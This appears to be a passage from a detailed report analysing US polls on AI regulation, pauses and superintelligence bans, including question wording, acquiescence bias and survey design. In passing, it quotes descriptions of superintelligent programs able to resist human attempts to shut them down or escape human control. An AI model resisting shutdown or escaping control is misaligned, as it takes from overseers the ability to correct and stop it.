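The closest thing to a test on actual legislation came on 3 September 2026, when Sanders announced a bill he had drawn up with Casar. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator sets rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence. Respondents to the 2025 surveys therefore had no party line to follow on the subject.

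Data for Progress, a polling firm, surveyed more than 1,300 likely voters on the bill and released the results the following Wednesday. According to Common Dreams, 68% would support it and 25% would oppose it, with majorities of Democrats (72%), independents (70%) and Republicans (63%) in favor. The Republican figure is comfortably above half even with the wide margin of error on a subgroup, which is impressive for a bill by two progressive politicians. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives only a day before the results came out, so his warning can't have had much effect on them.

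Common Dreams describes the plan put to respondents as one to "temporarily pause advanced AI development" and "permanently prohibit" work on superintelligent programs. Its article doesn't give the pollster's exact question, name an outside sponsor or mention any arguments against the bill shown to respondents. Without the question text, readers can't tell whether Data for Progress named Sanders, which would make the Republican support more surprising. They also can't tell how frightening the question made superintelligence sound. Few people would want to keep superintelligent programs legal if the question described them as Common Dreams does, as able to resist human attempts to shut them down.

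The poll also asked about a pause and a superintelligence ban together, which makes the result harder to interpret. If people said yes only when they liked both, at least 68% support each. If liking one was enough, support for one of them could be far lower. The poll is decent evidence that voters would accept the package, but it doesn't show which part they wanted.

### What campaigners make of the numbers

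Advocates use these results to tell politicians that restricting AI is politically safe, or even that failing to restrict it is politically dangerous. For example, in its April 2026 memo *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen warned lawmakers who side with the AI industry that they are "on the wrong side of public opinion". The group claimed that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment" and support "aggressive regulation or prohibition of AI".

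Most of the polls in the memo are about regulation, and Public Citizen has a strong case that the public wants some. It cites a Gallup survey in which 97% agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules, and an AI Policy Institute poll in which only 7% wanted no regulation.

There is much less evidence that the public supports prohibition. Apart from polls on particular uses such as weapons and deceptive political content, it comes mainly from the Future of Life Institute's survey. Public Citizen quotes the 64% for a pause and the 17% who would never allow expert-level AI, but omits the survey's strongest figure for a permanent ban, the 30% who would never allow superhuman AI. The claim of support for "regulation or prohibition" is almost impossible to fault, because everyone who wants regulation counts in its favour.

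The polls in the memo do not show that voters oppose AI's development. In an Ipsos poll the memo cites, 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down, but 76% felt that people need to keep up with the advancement of AI. These answers suggest that respondents expect AI development to continue but think it is moving too fast.

The Future of Life Institute also overstates one of its results. It reports that only 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", but that 5% wanted companies to develop AI "as quickly as possible". Others chose development through normal business processes, which arguably describes the status quo better. Together, the two groups were still a small minority, at 16% of adults for superhuman AI and 17% for expert-level AI. The 5% figure also comes from a separate question from the one on a pause, so the two results can't be combined to conclude that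 64% support a pause and 5% oppose it.

### Interested sponsors and easy questions

Critics can fairly object that organisations with a stake in the answer wrote many of these questions, and that most of them asked for a simple yes or no. AI Impacts, a research project that reviewed earlier polls, described the AI Policy Institute as a "pro-caution advocacy organization" and warned that Data for Progress and the research group Rethink Priorities may have agendas too.

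Sponsorship alone doesn't explain the majorities, though. Verasight had no campaign to promote, and its figure for a pause was slightly higher than the Future of Life Institute's. The lowest figure comes from Rethink Priorities, one of the groups that AI Impacts was suspicious of. It estimated that 51% of the population would support a pause on AI research, 25% would oppose it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. YouGov's polls had put support at 58% to 61%, and Rethink Priorities thinks its more neutral framing may account for the difference. So more neutral wording might lower support by 7 to 10 points, but supporters would still outnumber opponents by about two to one.

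Anthis and colleagues tested the effect of one-sided arguments more directly. In their 2023 supplement, they copied a YouGov question about the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had called for in an open letter that March, and 69.1% supported it. Because the question gave only the arguments in favour, they also asked a version framed from the critics' point of view, and support fell only to 65.9%. This is probably the advocates' best reply, because support should have fallen by much more than 3 points if the majority depended on hiding the other side.

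But the same survey suggests that questions asking people to approve of something may overstate support. When Anthis and colleagues asked about the pace of AI development, 48.9% said it was too fast, yet 71% agreed that they supported government regulation to slow it down. If both figures are shares of the whole sample, at least 22% supported slowing AI development but did not say it was too fast. Many of these people may have agreed because the statement sounded responsible and agreeing had no consequences for them.

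Support for a pause is also much lower when people can choose something milder. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September and not backed by a campaign, gave American adults four options for what AI companies should do. Among them, 30% chose stopping the development of powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. Three weeks earlier, Data for Progress had reported 68% support for a bill that included a pause.

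Advocates can answer that the two results don't conflict, because some of the 47% who preferred a slowdown would presumably accept a pause. They can also point out that Congress votes yes or no on a bill as written, so a support-or-oppose question resembles the decision politicians would have to defend to voters. This is a good argument that the majorities would accept a pause, but a poor one that they would demand it. A voter who would accept a pause but prefers safety standards has no reason to punish a politician who delivers the standards instead.

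Permission could also disappear once opponents started campaigning. The critics' version of the six-month question reduced support for the pause very little, but six months is a short wait. A pause until safety is proven might delay new medicines for years, and 83% of the people in the Future of Life Institute's survey thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI. A harder test would be to ask the same people whether they would still want a long pause if it delayed some cures.

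## The case that most people have not made up their minds

The third reading, unlike the first two, is that many people have no opinion about AI policy until a pollster asks for one. They know little about the subject, make up an answer on the spot and give the issue almost no weight when they vote. If that is right, a politician could learn little from the 66% who preferred safety standards to a ban, or the 68% who backed the Sanders and Casar bill, about what voters will want after a year of real debate.

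Jerusalem Demsas of The Argument takes roughly this view. Discussing the magazine's poll with Jain, she said that "the formation of public opinion on AI is literally happening in real time".

The claims that people know little about AI policy, care little about it and haven't made up their minds each need separate evidence, because a person can be ignorant or indifferent and still have a firm opinion. Many people who couldn't explain how a jet engine works firmly oppose a runway near their house. Others have strong feelings about changing the clocks twice a year but would never choose a candidate over it.

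### Answers without opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse called answers with no real opinion behind them "non-attitudes". His evidence came from interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960, which included questions such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse reported that only about 13 people in 20 took the same side of a typical question in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. The answers from 1956 also predicted those from 1960 about as well as the answers from 1958 did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have been better predictors. On the question about power and housing, the results looked as if a small group had firm opinions and everyone else answered at random.

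Other political scientists thought this was too harsh. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions cause much of the instability, since a definite but moderate view may not closely match any of the answer choices. John Zaller later proposed that most people have many half-formed and conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer based on whichever ones come to mind. On Zaller's account, a person could make up an answer about AI on the spot and still express something they believe.

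### What people know about AI

The most thorough test of this reading is a survey experiment with 11,418 respondents in the US, Germany and Italy, run between 10 October and 4 November 2024. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) wanted to know why AI had not become a divisive political issue even though many people expected it to destroy jobs. The main parties' leaders barely mentioned it on Facebook or in their latest election programmes. The researchers preregistered the experiment by publicly filing their plans in advance, which makes it harder to go looking for a striking result afterwards. They recruited respondents through Cint, the marketplace that the AI Policy Institute used, and the sample was slightly younger and more left-wing than the population.

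Respondents knew very little about the technology, even though they could earn 50 cents for a correct answer. Only about 12% could say, to within five robots, how many industrial robots their country had per 1,000 workers. When asked how systems like ChatGPT work, about 24% correctly chose prediction. The other two options were following a predefined set of rules and a form of intelligence that replicates the human brain. Because random guessing would have given 33%, many respondents must have had a mistaken idea rather than no idea.

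When Battiston and colleagues asked people to predict AI's effect on employment as a number, 66% predicted a decrease, 24% predicted an increase, and about 10% expected little change. But when they asked people to describe in their own words how automation and AI were affecting jobs, 30% gave no clear view. Some of that 30% may have disliked typing, and the group also includes answers that the researchers' AI classifier couldn't sort. The classifier also rated how certain each answer sounded. About 20% of the sample sounded both pessimistic and highly certain, far fewer than the 66% who had predicted job losses.

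Americans have had two more years to get used to AI since then. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 70% call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about it, up from 64% in 2024. But in a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 53% felt they knew "just some" or "hardly anything". Both figures are self-ratings, and the results of the robot and ChatGPT questions are a reason not to trust those very much.

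In the Quinnipiac survey, though, people who felt they knew more about AI were more likely to be very concerned about it. The share was 50% among those who felt they knew a great deal, 39% among those who felt they knew a good amount, 35% among those who felt they knew some and 31% among those who felt they knew hardly anything. This suggests that people don't worry about AI just because it is unfamiliar.

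People are less sure about the details of policy. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in February and March only 1% of adults were unsure whether the government had done too little or too much to regulate AI, but 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. The survey may have offered "not sure" more openly on the second question, which would exaggerate the gap. Even so, many people who want more regulation may well never have considered who would do it. The 36% who were unsure in Searchlight's question about a research ban fit the same pattern.

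### Three political speeches

If people's views on AI are shallow, a short statement should be able to change them. Battiston and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or none. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Respondents had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing.

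Among people who read no speech, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions about it. The table shows how many percentage points each speech changed these percentages by.

| Outcome | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses when giving reasons | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
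| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 (not significant) |

The pessimistic speech had the largest effect on demand for intervention, but about 61% were in favour even after the optimistic one. A politician can apparently move the figure by about 9 points with three paragraphs, which is a lot but not enough to overturn the majority. When the researchers dropped people who made several mistakes on the questions about the speech, the effects roughly doubled, so careless respondents clicking at random don't explain the shift. The people who read carefully seem to have been the most persuadable, although they may differ from the public in other ways.

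The speeches had less clear effects on views about particular policies. Support for taxing firms that use robots was clearly higher after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one, but neither group differed clearly from people who had read nothing. In the American sample, the pessimistic speech raised support for the tax by 3.4 points and the optimistic speech lowered it by 1.1, but neither change was significant at the 5% level.

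All three speeches slightly raised support for redistribution, which included a universal basic income and higher unemployment benefits. Even the optimistic speech about new jobs had this effect, though it gave respondents little reason to want higher unemployment benefits. Respondents could tick as many policies as they liked, and any speech may have prompted them to tick more. The result is probably the best evidence in the experiment for the third reading, because the change in answers depended little on what the speech argued.

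The effects on policy preferences didn't last. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the same people again a couple of months later and found no remaining difference between the groups in demand for intervention or in support for any specific policy. With roughly 750 people in each group, they could have missed a difference of 3 or 4 points, but they would probably have detected an effect as large as the original gap between the optimistic and pessimistic speech groups.

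Both sides can use this result. Opinions that a speech can shift in minutes don't seem settled, but people whose views return to where they started may have had a real leaning all along.

### Why the speeches lowered willingness to sign

The petitions were real and hosted on Change.org, with optimistic, balanced and pessimistic versions to match the speeches. Almost 43% of the sample said they intended to sign one, but about 3% of the sample did.

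That gap makes the stated support look flimsy, but it partly reflects how the survey worked. The polling company wouldn't let the researchers put the petition link next to the question, so it appeared only on the last screen, when respondents were ready to leave. Signing also meant moving to another website and supporting a cause publicly. Without a similar petition on healthcare or immigration for comparison, the 3% can't show that AI is an unusually weak cause. Battiston and colleagues stress that 3% across the whole population would mean 6.8 million American signatures. This seems too generous, since most Americans will never be paid to read about AI and then given a link to a petition.

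The people who signed were also more moderate than those who only said they would. In the group that read no speech, 17% said they would sign the pessimistic petition, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one. Of the real signatures, 52% went to the balanced petition, 36% to the pessimistic one and 12% to the optimistic one.

Politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential", according to the paper's title, apparently because the speeches mostly weakened what people already thought. Fewer people were willing to sign the pessimistic petition after the optimistic speech, and fewer were willing to sign the optimistic one after the balanced speech. Most of those who gave up on a petition didn't choose another, so the total number willing to sign fell. The drop came mainly from people who had no clear view beforehand. The speech may have made them realise that the subject was more complicated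 than they had assumed, though the experiment didn't test this.

An optimistic speech did not win signatures for the optimistic petition, perhaps because people are reluctant to join a cause they expect to fail. In the follow-up, respondents, even those who had chosen this petition, thought it would get by far the fewest signatures.

But the title claims more than the results support. The pessimistic speech didn't reduce willingness to sign, and it raised willingness by almost 7 points among people over 65. The other two speeches lowered it by about 5 points in the US, but the drop in Germany and Italy was smaller and not statistically significant. A campaign for a pause would presumably sound more like the pessimistic speech than the other two, although that speech was about jobs, not losing control of AI. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that such a campaign would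 put off its own supporters.

### How much AI matters to voters

In The Argument's poll, 27% of registered voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. According to Jain, 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. So about 7% of those who thought extinction likely listed AI, compared with 5% to 6% of everyone else. Given rounding and sampling error, this is practically no difference.

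This is hard to reconcile with a firm belief that AI will probably kill everyone, since someone who believed that would surely rank it above petrol prices. Many respondents probably meant something weaker, such as that the idea didn't sound absurd to them. But some may sincerely hold the belief and still vote on the cost of living, because they think the danger is far off or that no politician can do anything about it.

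Polls from around the November 2026 midterm elections also put AI well behind the main issues, but how far behind depends heavily on the question. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults, conducted from 8 to 12 October, in which 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 69% for healthcare and 64% for the war with Iran. Respondents could name many issues, so they hardly had to set priorities.

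Few people name AI when they have to think of an issue themselves. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 1,793 adults which one issue they would most like to hear congressional candidates talk about, without giving a list. Just 2% named technology or AI, and 27% didn't know or gave no answer. Pew asked the other half of its sample the same question with a list of five issues and an "other" option. With the list, the share choosing healthcare rose from 4% to 19%, the share choosing the economy rose from 27% to 47%, and only 2% gave no answer. AI wasn't on the list, but the comparison shows how much a list can inflate an issue's apparent importance. This effect probably explains much of the gap between AI's 2% and its 35%.

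Most voters in the 2026 midterms named something other than AI as the most important issue facing the country. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 named the economy and about 3 in 10 the state of democracy, so at most about 3 in 10 could have named anything else. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities in Gallup's last survey before the vote. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staffers, 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% picked inflation and the cost of living.

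Some evidence points the other way. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. But AI could still be a small issue, because those issues were not priorities for many voters in 2026 either. In Pew's open question, the environment got 1% and all social issues together got 2%.

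Data centres may matter more to voters than AI in general. In Gallup's October survey, 30% of registered voters said data centre construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran, as EconoTimes reports. CBS News (2026) describes data centres as an issue in the Ohio Senate race, where voters who opposed one being built in their community backed the winner, Democrat Sherrod Brown. But Democrats are more likely to oppose local data centres, by 69% to 54% in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, so many of these voters would have chosen Brown anyway.

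Voters also can't easily take their opinion on AI from their party, as many people do on subjects they haven't thought about. Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trust the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. If one party took up a ban or a pause, support might rise quickly among its own voters and fall among the other party's.

### Whether the worry is only noise

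The main reply to the third reading is that random answers wouldn't produce the steady or rising concern about AI that many pollsters have found. But a public with no opinions could still produce stable polls, just as about half the coins will land heads each time if a million people toss coins every month. A lopsided majority can also be stable for reasons other than settled opinion, such as a statement that is easy to agree with. It would be better evidence if different pollsters found opinion moving in the same direction, or if individual people gave the same answer twice.

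| Pollster | View | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Gallup | AI will reduce the number of US jobs | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
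| Quinnipiac University Poll | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (February–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) |

Gallup and Quinnipiac both recorded a rise in pessimism about AI of about 10 points between 2025 and 2026. They worded their questions differently, and Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% did in 2026. Noise is unlikely to explain such a large rise in both polls at the same time. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share with no opinion on whether AI would do more harm than good in their lives also fell from 18% to 11%, as one would expect if people were starting to make up their minds.

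The rise looks smaller over a longer period. In 2023, 40% of Gallup's respondents thought AI did more harm than good. That share dipped, then returned to 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac's comparison starts in April 2025, possibly close to the low point, so it may also show worry returning to an earlier level. The two small changes in Annenberg's figures are within the margin of error. These results fit a public that has worried about AI for years better than one that is growing more alarmed.

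Annenberg also has the closest thing to Converse's own test, because 1,241 people answered both of its surveys, about four months apart. The correlation between their answers on AI's impact on the US was 0.64, where 1 would mean that the first answer predicted the second perfectly and 0 that it didn't help at all. Most of Converse's policy questions gave correlations below 0.5, though over two years and with a different statistic. In the same Annenberg surveys, the correlation for how often people said they used AI was 0.66, so people were about as consistent in their expectations of AI as in reports of their own behaviour.

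The 0.64 probably overstates a little how consistent people's views are. It covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 people, apparently because the rest were unsure in at least one survey, and these are the people most likely to have no opinion. But it would be much lower if most people were answering at random. Annenberg did not ask about a ban or a pause, which limits how much this evidence helps advocates of either, since a person can be consistently pessimistic about AI and still have no idea what the law should be.

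Opinion did change on one policy, new data centres in the respondent's own area. Opposition rose from 49% to 61% between the two surveys, and by a similar amount among the people who answered both, so a change in who took part can't explain it. Opposition also rose in Quinnipiac's polls, from 65% in March to 72% in September. Of the opponents in March, 72% cited electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. People can picture these problems without knowing anything about how AI works. A research ban or a pause has no equally familiar consequences, so people's views on either could take longer to settle than their worry about AI.

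## How the alternative on offer changes support for a ban

In Verasight's 2025 survey, 67% of American adults supported a temporary pause on more powerful AI. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 21% of likely voters chose the option labelled "Ban", although it was also a pause. When the pollster put a different alternative beside that option, 63% chose it.

### The three pairings

The institute described three policies and offered them two at a time, with "not sure" as a third answer. The AI Policy Institute's toplines give the full wording:

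- **No regulation:** AI systems would face no regulatory requirements, and "all responsibility for illegal activity would fall on users".
- **Regulatory guardrails:** Companies would have to implement safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models. The models would need protections against extreme risks, such as people making bioweapons with AI or AI escaping human control.
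- **Ban:** Building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being", until more research proved that they would be safe.

| Pairing | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78–8 | 82–7 | 77–9 | 74–8 |
| Ban or no regulation | 63–17 | 73–11 | 56–24 | 60–17 |
| Guardrails or ban | 66–21 | 64–26 | 69–18 | 66–19 |

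Majorities prefer guardrails to the ban and the ban to no regulation. They also prefer guardrails to no regulation, so the three policies have an overall order. Majority preferences among three options don't always produce one, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

The wording of the ban hardly changed between its two pairings. In one, research had to prove that "these systems" would be safe, and in the other "these more powerful models". Both versions had a time limit, but the AI Policy Institute's web summary calls the policy an "outright ban" where it lost and a "temporary ban" where it won, which could easily lead readers to think that the time limit made the difference.

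### One electorate, two answers

The next table shows an invented electorate of 100 voters, none of whom changes their mind between questions. Their answers match the published results to within about one percentage point.

| Type of voter | Number | Guardrails or no regulation | Ban or no regulation | Guardrails or ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a ban most, then guardrails | 21 | Guardrails | Ban | Ban |
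| Wants guardrails most, then a ban | 42 | Guardrails | Ban | Guardrails |
| Wants guardrails most, then no regulation | 9 | Guardrails | No regulation | Guardrails |
| Wants guardrails most, unsure about the rest | 6 | Guardrails | Not sure | Guardrails |
| Wants no regulation most, then guardrails | 8 | No regulation | No regulation | Guardrails |
| Unsure about everything | 14 | Not sure | Not sure | Not sure |
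| **Result** | **100** | **78–8** | **63–17** | **65–21** |

Only the 42 voters who want guardrails most but would take a ban over nothing change their answer depending on the alternative. If a pollster asks this electorate whether it supports a pause and mentions no alternative, the 21 who want a ban most will say yes. The 42 probably will too if they assume that AI companies would otherwise carry on without rules, which brings support to 63%, close to Verasight's figure. If they assume that Congress would otherwise pass safety standards, many of them may say no.

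Other mixtures of voters could produce the same totals, within limits. The toplines list no separate subsamples for these questions, so everyone presumably answered all three. In that case, at least 42% of the real voters chose the ban over no regulation but didn't choose it over guardrails. But the totals show only that at least 29% held the full order of guardrails, then ban, then no regulation (66 + 63 − 100), so most voters may not have held the ranking that the majority results suggest.

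Saying that the public wants rules but rejects bans overstates its opposition to bans. Offered a choice between this ban and leaving AI companies alone, 63% of voters preferred the ban, and those may be the real choices if Congress never passes any standards. The AI Policy Institute interprets the result more as opposition to having no regulation than as support for prohibition. That seems right, but voters who mainly oppose having no regulation can still vote for a ban.

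A pause is the second choice of most people who would accept one. If a politician offered safety standards that voters believed in, a pause could lose up to two thirds of its support. Support for oversight is much more stable. It was at least 59% on all eight questions in the same poll, some of which forced a choice while others asked people whether they supported or opposed it.

### The same questions in January 2025

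The institute had tested very similar pairings 17 months earlier, in a poll of 1,228 people for Transformer, a news site about AI. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported the results, and the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* contains the questions. In that poll, the ban covered systems "larger" than existing ones, and the safety mandates were stricter than the later guardrails because they would have required a government board to certify each advanced model before its release.

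| Pairing | January 2025 | Not sure | June 2026 | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules or no regulation | 73–7 | 20% | 78–8 | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | 48–18 | 34% | 63–17 | 19% |
| Safety rules or ban | 58–20 | 22% | 66–21 | 13% |

Among people who picked a side, 74% preferred safety rules to a ban in January 2025, and 76% did in June 2026. These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the view that people haven't made up their minds, because random answers wouldn't produce the same lopsided split twice.

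The ban's lead over no regulation is less secure. A third of the January sample couldn't choose between them, and in Searchlight's August 2025 survey, which offered a research ban, slightly more people chose no regulation than the ban. People seem fairly sure that they want safety rules, but much less sure whether they would prefer a ban or no regulation if safety rules weren't an option.

Question order may explain part of the jump from 48% to 63%. If respondents saw the questions in the published order, the January sample compared the ban with no regulation before reading about the safety mandates, while the June sample had just chosen guardrails over no regulation. Some in June may have picked the ban as the closest remaining option to guardrails. Answer order also changed, and in June the winning option was listed second in all three pairings, which could favour it if people remember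 best what they read last. But the ban also beat no regulation in January, when it was listed first, so its position can't be the main reason it won.

A party gap has also appeared. In January 2025, 47% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans chose the ban over no regulation; in June 2026, 73% and 56% did. This 17-point gap contradicts the institute's report, which describes partisan differences as negligible and an 11-point gap on export controls as the widest in the study. The samples differ, so the change since January 2025 is uncertain. Still, the gap suggests that support for a ban could become partisan even while support for safety rules doesn't.

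### Guardrails that are assumed to work

The guardrails option had a built-in advantage because it required models to have protections against bioweapons and loss of human control without raising the possibility that nobody can build such protections. A voter who assumed they could be built had little reason to want a ban as well. Campaigners for a pause mostly doubt that they can be, and the institute's report acknowledges their view that keeping AI under human control is an unsolved problem in the systems that matter most.

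The 66–21 result therefore measures how people choose between a ban and standards they probably expect to work. It can't show what they would choose if they thought the standards might fail.

Another item in the poll suggests that the answer might be different. Of the same likely voters, 82% agreed that companies should hold off on building smarter-than-human AI until they can show they can control it. At least 61% of the sample must have agreed with this without choosing the ban over guardrails. They may see no contradiction, since the statement covers only smarter-than-human AI and doesn't mention a law, and some voters may think guardrails would enforce it. But if companies could never demonstrate control, the principle would permanently rule out building smarter-than-human AI.

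### Local data centres

The poll included a similar comparison for data centres. This time the wording of the ban was identical in both pairings: "new data centers would not be allowed to be built in your community". The ban won by 57% to 21% when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific regulation, but lost by 38% to 47% when the alternative was data centres with AI guardrails. Support for the ban fell by almost the same amount among Democrats (19 points), Republicans (20) and independents (18).

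The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) concludes that opposition depends less on the data centres than on whether they come with rules. The figures don't support this very well. When the alternative had guardrails, support for the local ban fell by a third, from 57% to 38%, while support for the ban on more powerful AI fell by two thirds, from 63% to 21%. The release also refers to majority support for data centres with guardrails, but they got only 47% against a ban and won a majority only against data centres without guardrails.

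Support for the local ban probably holds up better because the guardrails don't address what many opponents dislike. The list included safety requirements, transparency rules and help for workers who lose their jobs, but nothing about electricity bills, water or noise. It is more surprising that offering guardrails changed anyone's answer. One explanation is that the unregulated option combined two policies, allowing data centres and leaving AI companies without new rules. People who didn't mind the building but wanted AI regulated had no option that matched their view, and may have chosen the ban as a protest. If so, the 57% overstates how many people object to data centres themselves.

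### The habit of agreeing

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads them, a habit called acquiescence bias. *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, a 2024 paper on the use of surveys in AI research, lists it among the known weaknesses of surveys. It could have inflated the 82% agreement about smarter-than-human AI, because disagreeing would have meant defending the right to build machines that nobody can control.

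The 2023 supplement by Anthis and colleagues makes it possible to estimate the effect for one AI policy. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) explains that the agreement figures exclude people with no opinion. Of the rest, 71% agreed with a statement supporting government regulation that slows AI development. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 37% agreed with the opposite statement, "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development" (wording from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, 2025). The two shares add up to 108%, so at least some people agreed with both.

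Let *s* be the share who really support such regulation and *a* the number of points that the habit of agreeing adds to any statement. Then

71 = *s* + *a*

37 = (100 − *s*) + *a*

Adding the two equations gives 108 = 100 + 2*a*, so *a* is 4 and *s* is 67. This assumes that everybody with an opinion leans one way or the other, and that the habit inflates both answers equally. On those assumptions, the habit made a majority of 67% look like 71%, which is not very serious.

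The effect is often larger. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on whether chatbots share people's tendency to agree, cites psychologist Jon Krosnick's 1999 estimate of around 10%. Taking 10 points off the 82% would leave 72%, still a large majority.

People also agree with some proposals more than others. In the Future of Life Institute's February 2026 poll, 69% agreed that the law should prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Only 9% disagreed, and 24% were not sure. Agreement with the other four statements about human control in the same group was higher, at 76% to 85%, and fewer people were unsure. Respondents evidently saw a prohibition as a bigger step than an off switch. However, the poll had put them in a cautious mood by first asking them to choose between six pairs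 of statements about AI. In every pair, more people chose the more cautious statement.

### Experts, counterarguments and the middle answer

Pollsters first tested the wording of a pause question in spring 2023, when AI was far less capable and an open letter had just called for a six-month halt. These polls are too old to measure current opinion, but they are still useful as experiments on question wording.

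On 3 April, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 adults that "more than 1,000 technology leaders" had signed the letter because they feared "profound risks to society and humanity", and 69% supported a pause. When the company split a later sample into three groups, citing the experts made little difference. Support was 58% with no background, 61% with the case for a pause and 60% with both sides. Even with the supporters' case, support was 8 points lower than in the first poll, a larger gap than any between the three wordings, which suggests that who answers and when can matter more than whom the question cites.

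Rethink Priorities (2023) ran its own version later that April with 2,444 adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. It used a statistical model to adjust the results to the adult population. The question said that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and gave the view of others who disagreed.

Support in the Rethink Priorities poll was 51%, lower than in any of YouGov's versions. Rethink Priorities credits its more neutral framing, but that can't fully explain the difference, because support was still 60% in the earlier experiment when the question included a short counterargument. The neutral answer option is another likely cause. In the earlier version with both sides, 19% supported neither side, compared with 24% in the Rethink Priorities poll. If the neutral option drew those extra 5 points entirely from supporters, it would explain about half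 of the 9-point gap. The different sample could account for the rest.

The letter asked laboratories to stop voluntarily, which is a much weaker measure than making development illegal. Rethink Priorities thinks this may be why support for a pause didn't vary by party in its poll. The poll also found 70% support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Regulation was therefore more popular than a pause even when people didn't have to choose between them. People who expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose the pause.

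### "Until proven safe" and "never"

A flat ban on AI research can apparently be unpopular even when people aren't offered an alternative. In a British poll published by the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a ban on new AI research was the only policy tested that more people called a bad idea than a good one, and the question doesn't seem to have set it against an alternative. Removing the softer option may therefore not be enough to make every kind of ban popular.

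Adding a condition to a ban makes a large difference to support. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 17% of respondents thought nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, and another 40% thought development should wait until it was proven safe and controllable. A halt "until proven safe" could draw support from both groups, or 57%, while a permanent ban might draw only the 17%.

The condition also lets people agree on a law while disagreeing about what it would do. Someone who expects the proof within a year can support the halt alongside someone who expects it never to come. Their agreement would probably end soon after Congress had to decide whether developers had met the condition.

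Even without a forced choice, the three approaches with the most support in Bryson Gillette's full results for the same survey were all forms of regulation, including regulation "like software". The pause was among the top three only in some groups, such as women, people without a degree and people who knew least about what AI can do.

### A question that could settle it

None of these polls shows how many of the people who prefer safety standards would also be content with a pause. A good survey would ask people both to choose between laws and to rate each one separately.

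*Governing Artificial Intelligence* used a conjoint experiment to study support for AI regulation. Respondents saw two proposals side by side that differed in their purpose, in who would write the rules and in whether the rules applied nationally or internationally. They chose one proposal, then said how far they supported or opposed each. A pollster could use the same format to compare safety standards, a two-year pause, a pause until AI is proven safe and a permanent ban.

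Respondents would also need to know what happens if the law fails. One randomly chosen group could read that AI companies would then face no new rules, and another that safety standards would take effect instead. An 80% chance of detecting a real 10-point difference between two groups requires about 390 people in each, or about 730 with a design effect like that of the June 2026 poll. Four groups of that larger size would total around 2,900 people, which is large for a poll but ordinary for an academic survey.

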